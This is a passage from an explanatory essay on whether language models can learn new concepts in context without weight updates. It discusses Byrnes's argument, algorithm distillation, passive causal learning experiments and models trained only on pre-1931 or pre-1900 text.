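His argument leaves room for systems that do update their weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes several ways to combine the two kinds of learning. A model can write notes or draw further inferences from what it has read, retrieve them when needed, and later train on them, for instance by context distillation. The essay suggests that such combinations may be enough, and that the main obstacle may be the cost and difficulty of frequent updates. It also considers that something more basic may be missing, because people learn on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime, while a language model has a sharp boundary between its context and its weights.

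Byrnes would count such a system as a real learning algorithm, because engineers have programmed it to change the weights. He doubts that a group of language models cut off from the world could use one to invent useful concepts and absorb them, but he treats that as a separate question. Some people at Anthropic are more optimistic about continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying some evidence suggests the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. These forecasts come from people who build such systems, and they don't cover whether imitation alone would be enough.

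### Whether research needs whole new fields

The third main reply is that even if much of Byrnes's argument is right, it may not matter much. To automate AI research, a model may not need to invent anything as deep as linear algebra. Statistics, machine learning and the theory of computation already exist, and models have trained on all of them. Many improvements may need only a small extension of what people already know.

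Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from his argument that language models are stupid or can never become superintelligent. He also thinks a model can do a good deal of work that looks like learning without learning anything. A programmer starting on an unfamiliar project has to learn as she goes, but he suggests that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task just by recombining what they already knew.

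Mathematics is a harder case for Byrnes. He has written that mathematicians seem to agree that language models, despite impressive achievements, haven't produced useful new conceptual frameworks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that although a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a model, this doesn't stop models from reaching new insights, as they "have recently appeared to". A critic also cited a system that produced proofs and checked them with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Byrnes replied that people did mathematics for centuries without such a checker.

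His reply is true, but it doesn't make the proofs any less correct. If Lean accepts a proof, and the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, no one has to trust the model to trust the result. A proof written only in ordinary prose still needs experts to check it. But even a verified proof of an important theorem wouldn't settle the dispute about learning, because a model might find it by combining ideas from its training data. Better evidence would be a concept that a model introduced in one piece of work and then used fluently in later, different work. Removing the model's notes before the later work would show whether the concept had reached its weights.

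### Training on a record of learning

DeepMind researchers have tried to do roughly what Byrnes says can't be done. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers to imitate a learner over the whole course of its improvement. The method has three stages:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning program separately on many tasks, and save everything it does on each, from its first clumsy attempts until it performs about as well as possible.
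2. Train a transformer to predict each action from a stretch of the record that covers several attempts. Since the program gets better from one attempt to the next, the transformer can predict its actions well only by taking the improvement into account.
3. Freeze the transformer and give it a new task. Its context fills up with its own actions and rewards.

One of the tasks was Dark Room, a 9 by 9 grid with an invisible goal. The learner starts in the middle, has 20 moves per attempt and gets a reward whenever it reaches the goal, which stays in the same place between attempts. A harder version had an invisible key and an invisible door, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. Other tasks included a three-dimensional maze and a bandit with ten options. The bandit's reward was usually on an odd-numbered option in training, but in one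 test it was usually on an even-numbered one.

The transformer improved with practice in all of these environments, although its weights never changed. On the altered bandit, it did almost as well as the program it had imitated. A second transformer, trained in the same way but only on expert play, failed to explore and learn in most of the environments. This is good evidence that the first transformer learned something from the record of improvement that the second did not learn from expert play alone. The first transformer needed two to four attempts in its context before it learned to play nearly perfectly.

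The dispute is over what the first transformer learned. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* points out that the Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is. A very simple rule would do well on all of them: if an earlier attempt reached the goal, go back to the same place, and otherwise wander around. No square is more than eight moves from the middle, so one success is enough for nearly perfect play from then on. The critique also explains that the second transformer failed because experts always reach the goal, so their records contain no example of how to respond to an attempt that earned nothing.

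Laskin and colleagues also report that the transformer needed less practice than the program it had imitated. Byrnes thinks this kind of result proves little. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat the final enemy in a video game, and then beat it yourself on your second try, you have learned how to beat that enemy, not how to learn games. The comparison slightly understates what the transformer did, because it had to find goals that weren't in its training records. It had evidently learned a way of searching, but one that may work only for this family of tasks.

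A better test would be to stop training the original program halfway and train the transformer on the unfinished record. If the transformer then played well beyond the best play in that record, it would have copied something of how the program improves. Laskin and colleagues trained the original program to the end, so there was little left for the transformer to discover. When they started the transformer with examples of poor play on a new task, it improved until it was nearly perfect, but its training records already included nearly perfect play on similar tasks.

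Later studies have used much more varied tasks, including randomly generated ones, and report that transformers can adapt to tasks quite unlike those in their training. Byrnes has read a few of these papers and says that none shows a student discovering a better strategy than any its teacher used. One defender of this research offered a graph as a counterexample but later agreed that he had misread it. The teacher had probably kept improving beyond the end of the graph, and the student could have learned from that later play.

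### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Imitation might also pass on a method of finding things out. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether an agent could become a scientist by reading about earlier experiments and then doing its own. Some researchers had argued that a system trained only on recorded data can learn correlations but not causes.

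In the main experiment, five variables, A to E, affected one another in ways that changed with every episode. The agent first had five steps in which to set variables to chosen values and see what happened to the others. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible. The expert, a program, changed each variable in turn, worked out the causal links and chose the best action. The learner trained on the expert's records by behaviour cloning, without taking any actions itself.

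The researchers designed the training data so that D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. A learner that had only memorised which variables matter for E would ignore D. The trained learner earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's method better than any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had been followed by the highest value of E. In another version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the learner experimented on just those five, even in combinations that had never appeared in training.

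This is strong evidence that imitation can teach a method of experimenting that works on new causal links. It also shows a way around the problem of the driver's tail light, which the learner couldn't see. A learner that can run its own tests when it acts may be able to discover a fact that the recordings don't reveal.

Explanations helped with harder tasks. In one, the agent had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. The right object in training was unusual in colour, shape and texture, so the data didn't show which feature counted. Agents that also trained to predict explanations about one feature, such as shape or texture, later chose by that feature. Lampinen and colleagues then tried a written version of a related task on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. After four examples in which the key feature was always one of two, it could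 solve a problem that depended on a third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

None of this contradicts Byrnes. The agent learned a fixed procedure and used it to discover a few facts, such as that D affects E, which it could hold in memory until needed. It never had to form a concept and then use it to form another. Lampinen and colleagues also note that their causal systems were small, and they expect active practice to produce more robust strategies than recorded data alone. A much longer series of experiments, each depending on a concept the agent had worked out in the previous one, would come closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

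### Models that stop at a date

No one seems to have run the linear algebra experiment, but several groups have trained language models only on old text. The largest of these models is Talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reports that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In principle, anything discovered later is new to it. *Introducing talkie*, the team's account, repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

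The team has tried an easier test, giving Talkie a few short programs in Python, a language that didn't exist in 1930, and asking it to write more. *Meet talkie 1930 13b open weight llm* (2026), a blog post about the model, says that models trained on old text do far worse at this than models trained on the web, but improve slowly as they get larger. Byrnes could cite the wide gap in support of his view that concepts have to be in the weights, and his critics could cite the improvement in support of theirs, that larger models will make better use of their context. The published example is also easy. Talkie sees a program that encodes a message by shifting its letters and has to write one that decodes it, which takes little more than changing a plus sign to a minus.

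*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained on text from before 1900. It was then trained by reinforcement learning to explain observations that the physics of the time couldn't, such as the photoelectric effect. Its makers report a score of 0.58 on their physics test. It can't settle the argument about context, because the reinforcement learning changed its weights. The rewards may also have guided it towards modern physics, if the marking favoured modern answers.

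Leaks of later knowledge are a problem for all these models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several of them on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and found that they generally knew little about events after their cut-off dates. It warns that this doesn't rule out leaks, since a model may have learned about an old event from a modern account of it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) says that Talkie's makers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages because these can insert present-day facts into old text. It also explains that researchers can't simply tell a current model to forget what it knows about later events, because that knowledge still affects its answers.

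Byrnes's example wouldn't work for Talkie, because mathematicians invented matrices in the nineteenth century. A field that began after 1930 would work, such as the theory of computation that grew out of Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Researchers could put textbooks on it in the prompt of one copy of the model, fine-tune a second copy on the same books, and give both copies problems that the books don't solve. If the fine-tuned copy did much better, that would support Byrnes's claim that putting information in the context can't replace updating the weights. If both failed, the model might be too weak to learn the subject either way, so researchers would need to repeat the test with larger models.
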